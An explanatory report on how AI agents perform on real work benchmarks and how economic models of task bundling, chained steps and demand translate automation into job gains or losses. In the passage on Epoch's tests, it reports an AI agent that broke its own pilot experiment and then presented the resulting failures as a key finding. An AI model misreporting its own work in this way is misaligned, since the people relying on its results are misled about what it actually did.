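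*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, instead tests AI agents, systems that can use software and take many steps by themselves, on whole projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 real freelance assignments from 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours each. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

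At launch, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) The next best, Opus 4.8, reached 8.3%.

Epoch AI, a research group, used a third design, testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which six models attempted in October 2026. Epoch marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong tested two newer models and four others in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*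 (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard.

| Test | What the AI has to produce | What the score counts | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One deliverable, about 7 hours of work | Comparisons in which experts rate the AI's version at least equal | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project, at least 25 hours on average | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
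| Epoch's staff tasks | A piece of work that Epoch's staff do regularly | Criteria met, with 100% needed to hand over the task | 65% (October 2026) | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

### Do finished tasks add up to finished projects?

On the two larger tests, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons and completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some of the gap comes from differences other than the size of the work. The freelance projects include animation, game development and architectural design, which require kinds of files and visual judgement that most office documents do not, and the two tests use different evaluators. But much of the gap is what one would expect if a project is a series of tasks and a client rejects it when one of them goes badly wrong.

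Suppose a project has ten steps and the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, regardless of how the others went. Then

chance of completing the project = p^10

If a project has ten independent steps that must all be right, an agent that gets 90% of steps right completes 35% of projects. An agent that gets 69% of steps right completes 2.5% of projects, and one that gets 83% right completes 15.8%, so a sixfold rise in completed projects may come from a fairly ordinary improvement on single steps. Further progress also looks sudden, since the agent completes 60% of projects when it gets 95% of steps right and 90% when it gets 99% right.

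Errors in real projects can do less damage than this, because an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, and a client may forgive a small one. They can also do more, because one error may spoil everything after it. Hong and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of the models' answers too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone scoring the steps separately might have passed the write-up, but the set-up error made its conclusion worthless.

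For the same reason, Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had handed it in. The score does not measure how long a person would need to fix the outputs. The models are already very useful if repairs take an hour on a task that used to take a day, but they save no time if someone has to start again.

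Epoch's test also understates progress in one respect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, the results will keep showing that AI cannot do the remaining tasks, even as the number it can do grows.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. A freelance client has already decided what they want and written it down, but in most salaried jobs, working that out is part of the work. Lund and colleagues similarly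 point out that no list of tasks includes unwritten knowledge or relationships with colleagues.

### When the task that AI takes over gets bigger

The 2023 raters imagined a chatbot that read a couple of thousand words and replied. An agent that completes a 25-hour project does work that no single O*NET entry describes. It may read the brief, gather and analyse the data, and write the report, each of which could be a separate entry. For an employer who can hand over the whole project, the scores of the separate entries matter less than whether the result is good enough.

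Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions are long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating work to an agent, has one human instruction. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chats, and about two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same kind of work. A gap remains when both use the same model, so the product seems to matter as well as the model's ability.

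A count of conversations gives each one the same weight, but building an app takes more than three times as much computing as the median conversation, measured by the text Claude processes and generates, and an explanation takes about a fifth of the median. If most of the work moves into a few long sessions, the count could show an occupation's use of AI falling while the amount of work AI does for it rises. Anthropic has started to record what each conversation produces, such as a report, an email or an app, which brings the records closer to the unit that the performance tests use.

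Giving AI larger units of work also changes what people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person rose, with more code written, more sales closed and more contracts processed. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and employees now spend time building tools to keep track of what the agents are doing, which they did not have to do before. Few other firms will look like this yet, because Anthropic sells this technology and has rebuilt its work around it.

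## What happens to a job when some of its tasks are automated

Most exposure scores cannot represent a change in people's work like the one at Anthropic, because they share the standard task model's assumption that tasks are separable, meaning that automating one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption lets researchers score each task by itself and add up the results. Imas and Shukla think the assumption is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. In cooking, for example, skipping one step of a recipe can ruin the whole meal.

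Suppose a job has four tasks that each take a quarter of the day, and AI can do two of them as well as the worker can, so the job is 50% exposed. If the tasks are separable, automating those two frees half the day, and the worker can produce twice as much or the firm can produce the same amount with half the staff. If the tasks depend on one another, the same 50% exposure can lead to very different results.

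### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known model of dependent tasks in 1993. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output is the product of the quality of every task:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, one task with a quality of zero makes the output worthless, however good the rest is. This also explains why AI agents that do well on single steps can still fail most whole projects. In a 2015 passage quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor drew the more hopeful conclusion that if machines make some steps more reliable or cheaper, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

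Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a single job. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If the firm rents a machine that does one task at a given quality, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

In the example with four tasks, let the worker spend two hours on each and achieve a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI now does two of the tasks at quality q. The worker spends four hours on each of the other two, which doubles their quality to 2. Then

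output = q × q × 2 × 2 = 4q²

Output rises if q is above 0.5, so AI can do its two tasks considerably worse than the worker did and still raise output. Output roughly doubles at a quality of 0.7 and quadruples at 1. The separable calculation gave only a doubling because it assumed the worker would use the freed time to repeat the same work at the same quality.

More generally, if AI takes over k of n tasks, output rises when

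q > ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

where q is the AI's quality relative to what the worker achieved before. The next table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the four tasks, each at a quality of 1.

| Tasks automated | Share of tasks automated | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 4 |
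| 4 | 100% | No worker | 1 |

Automating the last task raises the share of automated tasks by the same amount as automating any earlier one, but it also ends the firm's dependence on the worker. As long as one task needs a person, the firm produces nothing without the worker. Once AI can do that task too, the firm can produce 1 unit without the worker, compared with 4 units earlier with the worker. Leaving aside the cost of the AI, the firm is better off without the worker if the wage is worth more than the 3 units it gives up.

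The model also shows why firms may adopt AI in jumps. Suppose renting AI costs 1.4 units of output per task. Automating one task leaves the firm with 2.37 − 1.4 = 0.97 units, slightly less than it had before. Automating two leaves it with 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 units, more than it had before. A manager who tried AI on one task at a time would conclude that it isn't worth renting.

These large gains depend on quality rising in proportion to time. An accountant who spends twice as long on a simple reconciliation will probably not do it twice as well. If quality rises only with the square root of time, output in the example is 2q². Output then rises only if AI quality exceeds about 0.71, and AI that is as good as the worker only doubles output, as in the separable case. The focus mechanism is therefore strongest in jobs where extra attention greatly improves the result, such as those that involve preparing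 for difficult negotiations.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one task better makes the others more valuable. They recommend instead identifying the bottlenecks, the tasks that limit the quality of the overall work, and examining how automation changes the time workers spend on them.

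### The last ten per cent

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Amodei expected the remaining work to grow until it filled the day, and people to become far more productive. This was more optimistic than Amodei's earlier warnings that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

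Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes two possible outcomes for lawyers if software reviews routine documents. Lawyers can spend more time understanding clients and testing strategies. The service gets better and cheaper, and more people may buy it. Alternatively, there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends largely on how customers respond, but also on the quality of the AI.

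In the O-ring formula, a job's output is the product of how well each task is done. Suppose a job has ten tasks and AI takes over nine. The worker spends the whole day on the tenth and does it ten times as well, so output is 10q⁹ times its previous level, where q is the AI's quality on each task. At a quality of 0.9, output is almost four times as high as before. At 0.77 it is about the same, and at 0.7 it falls by 60%, so a sensible firm would not automate the nine tasks with AI that mediocre. The more tasks AI takes over, the better it has to be at each to keep output from falling.

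A high average exposure score does not show whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks or minor tasks. If the lawyer's last 10% is advising clients, the time saved on documents can improve that advice, but if it is filing, hardly anyone will pay more for more careful filing. Gans suggests pairing exposure scores with records of how workers use their time before and after adoption, and with measures of the quality of the remaining tasks. Without such data, nobody can tell how large the focus effect is in real jobs.

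### Chains of steps and the cost of handovers

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of tasks, which the O-ring model leaves out. It divides production into a fixed sequence of steps, which correspond to the tasks in O*NET. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps while a person checks only the last one, an arrangement the paper calls an AI chain.

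One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps as one chain. The data scientist would then check the report without checking the data or the analysis separately.

A chain saves checking time, but it fails if any step in it fails. The expected time it costs a person is

time to prompt and check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

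where each q is the chance that AI gets that step right. The worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, shown here with the times in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI. The person does the first two by hand, and the total is 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as one chain, it succeeds about 26% of the time, so it needs 3.9 attempts on average. Each attempt takes only the four minutes needed for the last step, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time and that step alone would take less time by hand. A score that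 rated each step separately would have assigned the second step to a person.

The order of a job's steps can matter as much as how many of them AI can do. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that are hard for AI and two that are easier. If hard and easy steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain, and the work takes about 24 minutes. Both versions of the job have the same exposure score.

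Small improvements in AI can also have sudden effects. Demirer and colleagues describe a job that takes 14 minutes by hand and has one hard and one easy step. Below an AI quality of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and the time falls by less than 4 minutes. Above 0.92, it uses AI for both steps in a chain, and the time falls by another 6 minutes as quality approaches 1.

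The calculation assumes that the person who checks the last step notices when an earlier one went wrong, but sometimes nobody would. For example, someone who read only GPT-6 Astra's write-up of its faulty pilot experiment could have believed it. If checkers miss errors like this, firms will either use shorter chains or accept worse work.

Over a longer period, firms can also change which steps belong to which job. In the model, a worker's wage rises with the total skill the job needs, and the firm pays that wage for every minute, including those spent on easy work. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's pay for it. This is a reason to split jobs. But each split creates a handover, in which one worker has to explain to the next what they did and why, and that takes time. The cost of a job is

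total skill needed × (time on tasks + time on handover)

An earlier version of the paper gives an example. One step needs a skill of 2 and takes 4 hours, the next needs a skill of 4 and takes 2 hours, and a handover takes 5 hours. One worker doing both steps costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36. Two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm has two jobs. If AI reduces each step to a skill of 2 and 2 hours, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18, so the firm merges the jobs. But AI could also make handovers quicker, for instance by summarising what the first worker did. If it also cuts the handover from 5 hours to 3, two specialists cost 14, and the firm keeps the jobs separate.

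Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because that depends on how much skill and time AI removes from the tasks compared with how much it removes from the handovers.

They tested the short-run part of the model with the 2023 exposure scores and Anthropic's records of Claude use. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had recorded in sequence. Three results fit the model:

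- AI-executed steps occurred next to each other more often than chance would produce.
- Similar steps were more likely to be done with AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps.
- Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those in which the exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer steps.

The chains in the data are short. In the earlier version of the paper, unbroken runs of AI-executed tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, so more than half of the runs must have been single tasks. The average was still well above the result when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random 1,000 times. The records do not include whether anyone checked the work between two steps, so neighbouring AI steps may not be chains in the model's sense. Neighbouring tasks may also resemble each other, so AI would suit both for the same reason. Comparing similar steps in different workflows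 reduces this problem but does not remove it. The long-run part of the model is untested because too little time has passed for firms to redesign their jobs.

### Strong and weak bundles

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that employers buy jobs, not tasks, so what matters is how costly it is to take a task out of a job. Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) models a job as two tasks. AI can help the worker with one of them, or do that task alone while a person does the other.

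A job is a weak bundle of tasks if separating them costs little. AI then takes over the task it can do, the job becomes narrower, and employment can fall if customers do not buy much more. A job is a strong bundle if separating its tasks is expensive. In that case, AI makes the worker better at the job, and the worker keeps the larger share of what customers pay.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes three things that make a bundle stronger:

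- **Unpredictable demand.** A customer who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a serious problem with the account. At a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years, a senior manager said that switching between AI and people would cost too much in coordination.
- **Spillovers between tasks.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
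- **Shared responsibility for the result.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell whose contribution was at fault. Banks, regulators and clients want a person who answers for it.

In 2013, Autor similarly conjectured that many middle-skill jobs would survive because splitting off their routine tasks would substantially reduce quality. Autor's example was technical support. A firm can use a computer to look up known faults and a worker who can only read aloud from the screen and make polite conversation, but customers hate this because nobody they talk to can solve the problem. Autor expected growth in jobs that combine technical knowledge with dealing with people, such as radiology technician and nurse technician.

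Accountants and bookkeeping clerks illustrate the difference between strong and weak bundles. Frey and Osborne's method gave them almost the same probability of automation, 94% and 98%. Garicano counts clerical bookkeeping as a weak bundle and accounting as a strong one, because an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs audits and is legally liable for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that by 2034 employment will grow by 5% for accountants and auditors and fall by 6% for the clerks. These forecasts are consistent with Garicano's distinction, but they don't show that his explanation is correct.

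Online booking took over much of travel agents' work of searching for flights and issuing tickets, and their employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved to expensive, customised trips and charge planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of this rise may have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise.

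The theory's main weakness is that it has no measure of a bundle's strength that is independent of whether the job survives, so any surviving job can be called a strong bundle. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk Garicano gave in July, there is not yet good research on which bundles will survive. Garicano expects the surviving bundles to combine high cognitive and social skills.

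Garicano also describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do the work without a person. Cruise control is below it because it only helps a driver, while a self-driving car is above it. The threshold is higher for messier jobs. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* lists nurses, store managers and factory managers among the jobs where AI is still mostly below it. Garicano argues separately that the work of entrepreneurs and senior managers depends on authority. Someone has to settle conflicts that contracts don't cover and bear the consequences, and nobody can sue or dismiss an AI agent. Garicano accepts that AI could acquire such standing in principle, but the courts, licences and company registers that give it to people took centuries to develop.

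### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

Radiology is the most frequently cited test of these ideas. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the FDA, the US medical regulator. They spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in short supply, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that since 2016 the number of American radiologists has risen by 17% and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000.

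One explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent they are, discuss them with other doctors and sign the reports. In an interview with Mounk, Garicano said radiologists spend only 30% of their time looking at scans. If that figure is right, and AI did all of the looking while nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 43% more patients, and hospitals could treat the same number of patients with 30% fewer radiologists. The other 70% of the work therefore explains why the profession did not disappear, but not why it grew.

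Growth in radiology requires more demand for scans, which an ageing population creates with or without AI. Training a radiologist takes many years, so when demand rises, shortages and higher pay last a long time. The salary figures fit the focus mechanism, in which AI makes the remaining work more valuable, but they fit an ordinary shortage equally well.

Liability and regulation also help hold a job's tasks together. Radiologists sign the reports, and if a scan is misread, patients and courts need someone to hold responsible. As long as a radiologist has to approve each report, AI that reads scans perfectly saves less time than its accuracy suggests. Garicano counts this as one reason the bundle of tasks is strong, but a change in the law could weaken the bundle even if the work and the technology stayed the same.

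The radiology case shows that a job does not necessarily disappear within ten years of AI becoming able to do its main task. It does not show what would happen if hospitals let AI read scans alone, because most of the tools help radiologists read scans instead of replacing them. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare radiology with a similar specialty whose patients are also ageing but which uses little AI.

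### How firms can take bundles apart

Strong bundles depend on how firms organise work, and firms can reorganise it. Garicano also makes this point, and considers unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If coordination becomes easier, AI does more of the tasks and leaves little of the job. More people can do what remains, so pay falls. Lamplighters lost their work in a similar way when power companies reorganised street lighting.

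In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models when automation splits a job and when it broadens one. In the model, the wage for a job depends on its most expert task, so a firm wastes money when an expert does simple work. But if the firm gives the simple work to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. A machine with a standardised interface, which anyone can operate without that background, makes it worthwhile to split the job. A machine that only works well for someone who knows the case can make the job broader. AI that passes context between workers can change which tasks belong to which job without automating any of them.

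In Gans's model, a strong bundle that protects the top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a law firm might keep its lawyers because clients want a person to be responsible, but eliminate its paralegals' jobs because the lawyers can use AI for the research that paralegals used to do.

If AI comes to read most scans, hospitals will face this kind of choice. They could create one broad role that combines advising other doctors with supervising the AI, or split these tasks between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. Gans points out that in either case, a study that holds occupations fixed would miss much of the effect on workers. A skill that used to determine a radiologist's salary might no longer matter, and one that hardly counted could become central.

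Imas and Shukla argue that jobs with few tasks are in more danger than their exposure scores suggest. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker also does 19 other tasks, the firm gains some productivity but still needs the worker. If this is the only task left, the firm saves the entire wage. Firms therefore have a much stronger reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, even when the technology is not quite ready.

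The main example is long-haul trucking. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long routes the job is narrow. It consists mostly of moving the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle loading and logistics. Drivers have low exposure scores on measures designed for language models, which cannot drive. But companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks commercially on certain routes. Warehouse jobs such as picking, packing and sorting are also narrow, and some firms abroad run warehouses around the clock with very few people. A management consultant has a much higher exposure score but does at least seven or eight different kinds of work, and may gain from AI that prepares the slides.

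However, the number of tasks in a job is not a simple measure of its safety, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. A list could split a driver's job into inspecting the truck, planning the route, driving, refuelling and filling in logs. The tasks besides driving protect the driver from replacement by a self-driving truck only if a depot worker couldn't do them before departure or after arrival.

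A reader commenting on Imas and Shukla's article points out that workers in complex jobs may get little warning. If a firm profits only once the last task is automated, it may not try to replace people until AI tools developed elsewhere can already do most of the work. The job then goes from broad to narrow without anyone redesigning it, and it can disappear almost overnight. Separable jobs would shrink gradually as firms automated one task after another.

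In the O-ring model, full automation may also be delayed because a worker with only one task left spends the whole day on it and does it far better than before. In the example with four tasks, the worker reaches a quality of 4 on the last one, so AI that matched the worker's original quality of 1 would cut output by three quarters. A firm will replace the worker only if the wage it saves is worth more than the output it loses. But the higher quality also tends to raise the worker's wage, which makes replacement more attractive. Rising pay in a heavily automated job is therefore weak evidence that the job is safe.

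## How demand turns time saved into hiring or job losses

Suppose AI cuts the time an accounting firm needs for each tax return by a fifth. Its ten accountants can now prepare 25% more returns. Whether the firm hires, dismisses people or stays at ten depends mostly on how many more returns customers want at a lower price. A list of an accountant's tasks can at best help estimate how much time AI saves, not how much demand will grow.

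Economists measure customers' response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

### From time saved to a headcount

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simple rule. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A, labour is the only cost, the wage stays the same, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. If ε is the elasticity and stays constant, purchases rise by a factor of A^ε. Each worker now produces A times as much, so

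employment after / employment before = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

For the tax returns, A is 1.25 and the price falls by 20%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 12% more returns and firms need about 11% fewer accountants. If it is 1, customers buy 25% more and firms need the same number of accountants. If it is 2, customers buy 56% more and firms need 25% more accountants. The software and the exposure score are the same in all three cases.

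Bigger time savings cause larger job losses when demand is inelastic and larger job gains when it is elastic. The "80% exposed" accountant whose chatbot frees 16 hours of a 40-hour week can do 1.67 times as much work per hour (A = 1.67). That means 23% fewer accountants at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and 67% more at an elasticity of 2. Faster technical change therefore creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, which is why Bessen disputes the common view that it destroys more jobs. This no longer holds if AI does the entire job, because extra sales then create no work for people.

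Employment usually grows less, or falls more, than the rule implies. An accounting firm also pays for offices, software and insurance, which don't get cheaper when accountants work faster. A firm with few competitors may also keep some of the saving as profit. The next table shows how the number of accountants changes in each case when AI again saves a fifth of their time.

| Labour's share of costs | Saving passed on to customers | Fall in price | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
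|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 20% | −11% | 0% | +25% |
| 60% | All | 12% | −15% | −9% | +3% |
| 100% | Half | 10% | −16% | −11% | −1% |
| 60% | Half | 6% | −17% | −15% | −9% |
| Any | None | 0% | −20% | −20% | −20% |

When labour is 60% of costs, employment grows only if the price elasticity of demand is above about 1.75, even if customers get the whole saving. But Bessen notes that technology can also improve quality or speed up delivery, which raises sales at any given price.

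The elasticity of demand also depends on whether it is measured for one firm or for the whole profession. A single accounting firm that cuts its price can attract its rivals' customers, so its sales may rise a lot. If all firms cut their prices together, their total sales grow only if clients buy more accounting. The first firms to adopt AI may therefore hire while the profession shrinks.

### Cotton cloth, from growth to collapse

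Bessen used the rule to explain why industries can add jobs for decades while machines save labour, and then lose most of them. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed many more workers. Makers of broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011.

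Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for cloth and value them differently. A first set of clothes is worth buying even at a high price, while curtains are worth it only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, people buy it for only a few of these uses, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut leads to hardly any.

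Suppose the elasticity of demand is proportional to the price, as in one of the demand curves Bessen considers, and output per worker keeps doubling.

| Price | Elasticity at that price | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 | 136 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 112 |
| 12.5 | 0.25 | 72 |

The technology improves by the same proportion at every step, but the first doubling adds 36 workers and the third removes 40. Someone who studied only the first doubling would draw the wrong conclusion about the other two.

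Bessen's rough estimates for real industries follow this pattern. The elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. A 25% rise in output per worker would have raised cotton employment by about 29% at the 1810 elasticity and cut it by about 20% at the 1995 elasticity.

The model fits the historical data very closely, but Bessen estimated it after employment had already risen and fallen, so nobody in 1850 could have used it to predict when employment would peak. Even though it allows for imports, the model overestimates textile employment after 1995, when globalisation hurt the industry. It also assumes that no close substitute for the product becomes much cheaper, which was not true for bank tellers.

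### Bank tellers, before and after the mobile phone

Cash machines took over one of bank tellers' main tasks, yet the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports this using figures Bessen collected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* attributes the growth in teller jobs to new bank branches. That fits the rule, since a branch that needs fewer tellers costs less to run, so banks can afford more branches.

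Accounts of this history often leave out the later fall in teller jobs. There were 520,500 in 2014, according to official figures in the trade publication CUInsight, and government statisticians expected around 480,000 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 in 2025, 35% fewer than in 2014, and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. Job postings for tellers have fallen even more than employment, by almost two-thirds since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

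Online and mobile banking caused much of the decline. A customer who deposits a cheque by phone does not visit the branch, and banks have closed branches as visits have fallen. An elasticity for branch services could have helped to predict the effect of cash machines, which made branches cheaper. It could not have helped to predict the effect of phones, because it measures how customers respond to the price of branch services, not to a new alternative.

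The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online and mobile banking to contribute to a decline in teller employment, but it underestimated how large the decline would be. It projected a fall of 8.3% between 2016 and 2026, and by 2025 employment had already fallen by about a third.

### Average exposure and concentrated exposure

Bessen's cases cover one industry or occupation at a time. To separate the effects of AI on many occupations at once, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied publicly traded American companies between 2014 and 2023. In their model, two statistics summarise how AI changes a firm's demand for one occupation relative to its others. The first is the average exposure of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance. The second is how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks:

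concentration = weighted average of (task's exposure − average exposure)²

Suppose a job has four equally important tasks. A basic chatbot helps a little with all of them, so each has an exposure of 0.25. The average is 0.25 and the concentration is zero. An automatic system for expense reports does one task completely and none of the others, so the exposures are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is still 0.25, but the concentration is 0.19. An ordinary exposure score would treat the two cases as the same.

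The model predicts that the chatbot is worse for employment. When AI makes one task cheap to automate, the worker can spend the saved time on the other three, which are worth more when the whole job gets done faster. When AI makes every task a little cheaper to automate, there is no unaffected task to move to. As in the O-ring model, the result depends on the time that automation frees for other tasks, but here extra hours bring diminishing returns and a badly done task does not ruin the rest.

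An occupation's average exposure to AI does not have to reduce its employment. AI replaces labour within a task, but it also makes the occupation's work cheaper. A firm may then use more of its accountants' work, for example, in place of other occupations' work. Whether employment in the occupation rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

Hampole and colleagues compare sales managers with telemarketers. AI that automates dealings with customers affects both occupations about equally on average, but sales managers' exposure is more concentrated in certain tasks. Their model therefore predicts smaller job losses for sales managers.

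### Finding out what firms use AI for

Most exposure measures give an occupation the same score at every employer. Hampole and colleagues wanted to know what each company was using AI for, so they read the online profiles of the employees who built its AI systems. The data came from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They searched job descriptions for AI-related keywords.
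2. A language model extracted the specific uses of AI, such as forecasting fraud in car and home loans at JPMorgan. This produced more than a million uses from about 500,000 positions.
3. Software compared the wording of each use with the wording of each O*NET task, and counted the closest 5% of all pairs as matches.
4. A task's exposure at a firm was the share of the firm's AI uses that matched it. The researchers then scaled exposure by how many uses the firm had.

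Two people in the same occupation can have different scores. At JPMorgan, AI for fraud detection and financial forecasting matched accountants' tasks, while at Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains matched purchasing managers' tasks.

The method misses firms that buy AI instead of building it, but the share of firms it identifies as AI users has a correlation of 0.9 with a Census Bureau survey across industries and firm sizes. LinkedIn profiles also overrepresent professionals. The researchers left computer and mathematical occupations out of the employment estimates because these workers often build or maintain the AI. This makes sense for measuring substitution, but the results do not cover programmers.

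They first checked that exposure reflected substitution by comparing tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between tasks, the firm's adverts mentioned the related skills about 2% less over the next five years.

### A large direct effect, mostly offset

Companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison could mistake a firm's general success for an effect of AI. To avoid this, Hampole and colleagues used differences in where firms had recruited before modern AI spread. For example, State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial firms, but State Street hired mostly from universities in New England and BNY Mellon from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the firm that already recruited there could adopt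 AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

The researchers estimated three effects over five years, each for an increase of one standard deviation:

| What increases | What changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of an occupation at a firm | The occupation's share of the firm's employment | −14.5% |
| Concentration of that exposure | The occupation's share of the firm's employment | +7.5% |
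| The firm's use of AI | The firm's total employment | +6.8 percentage points |

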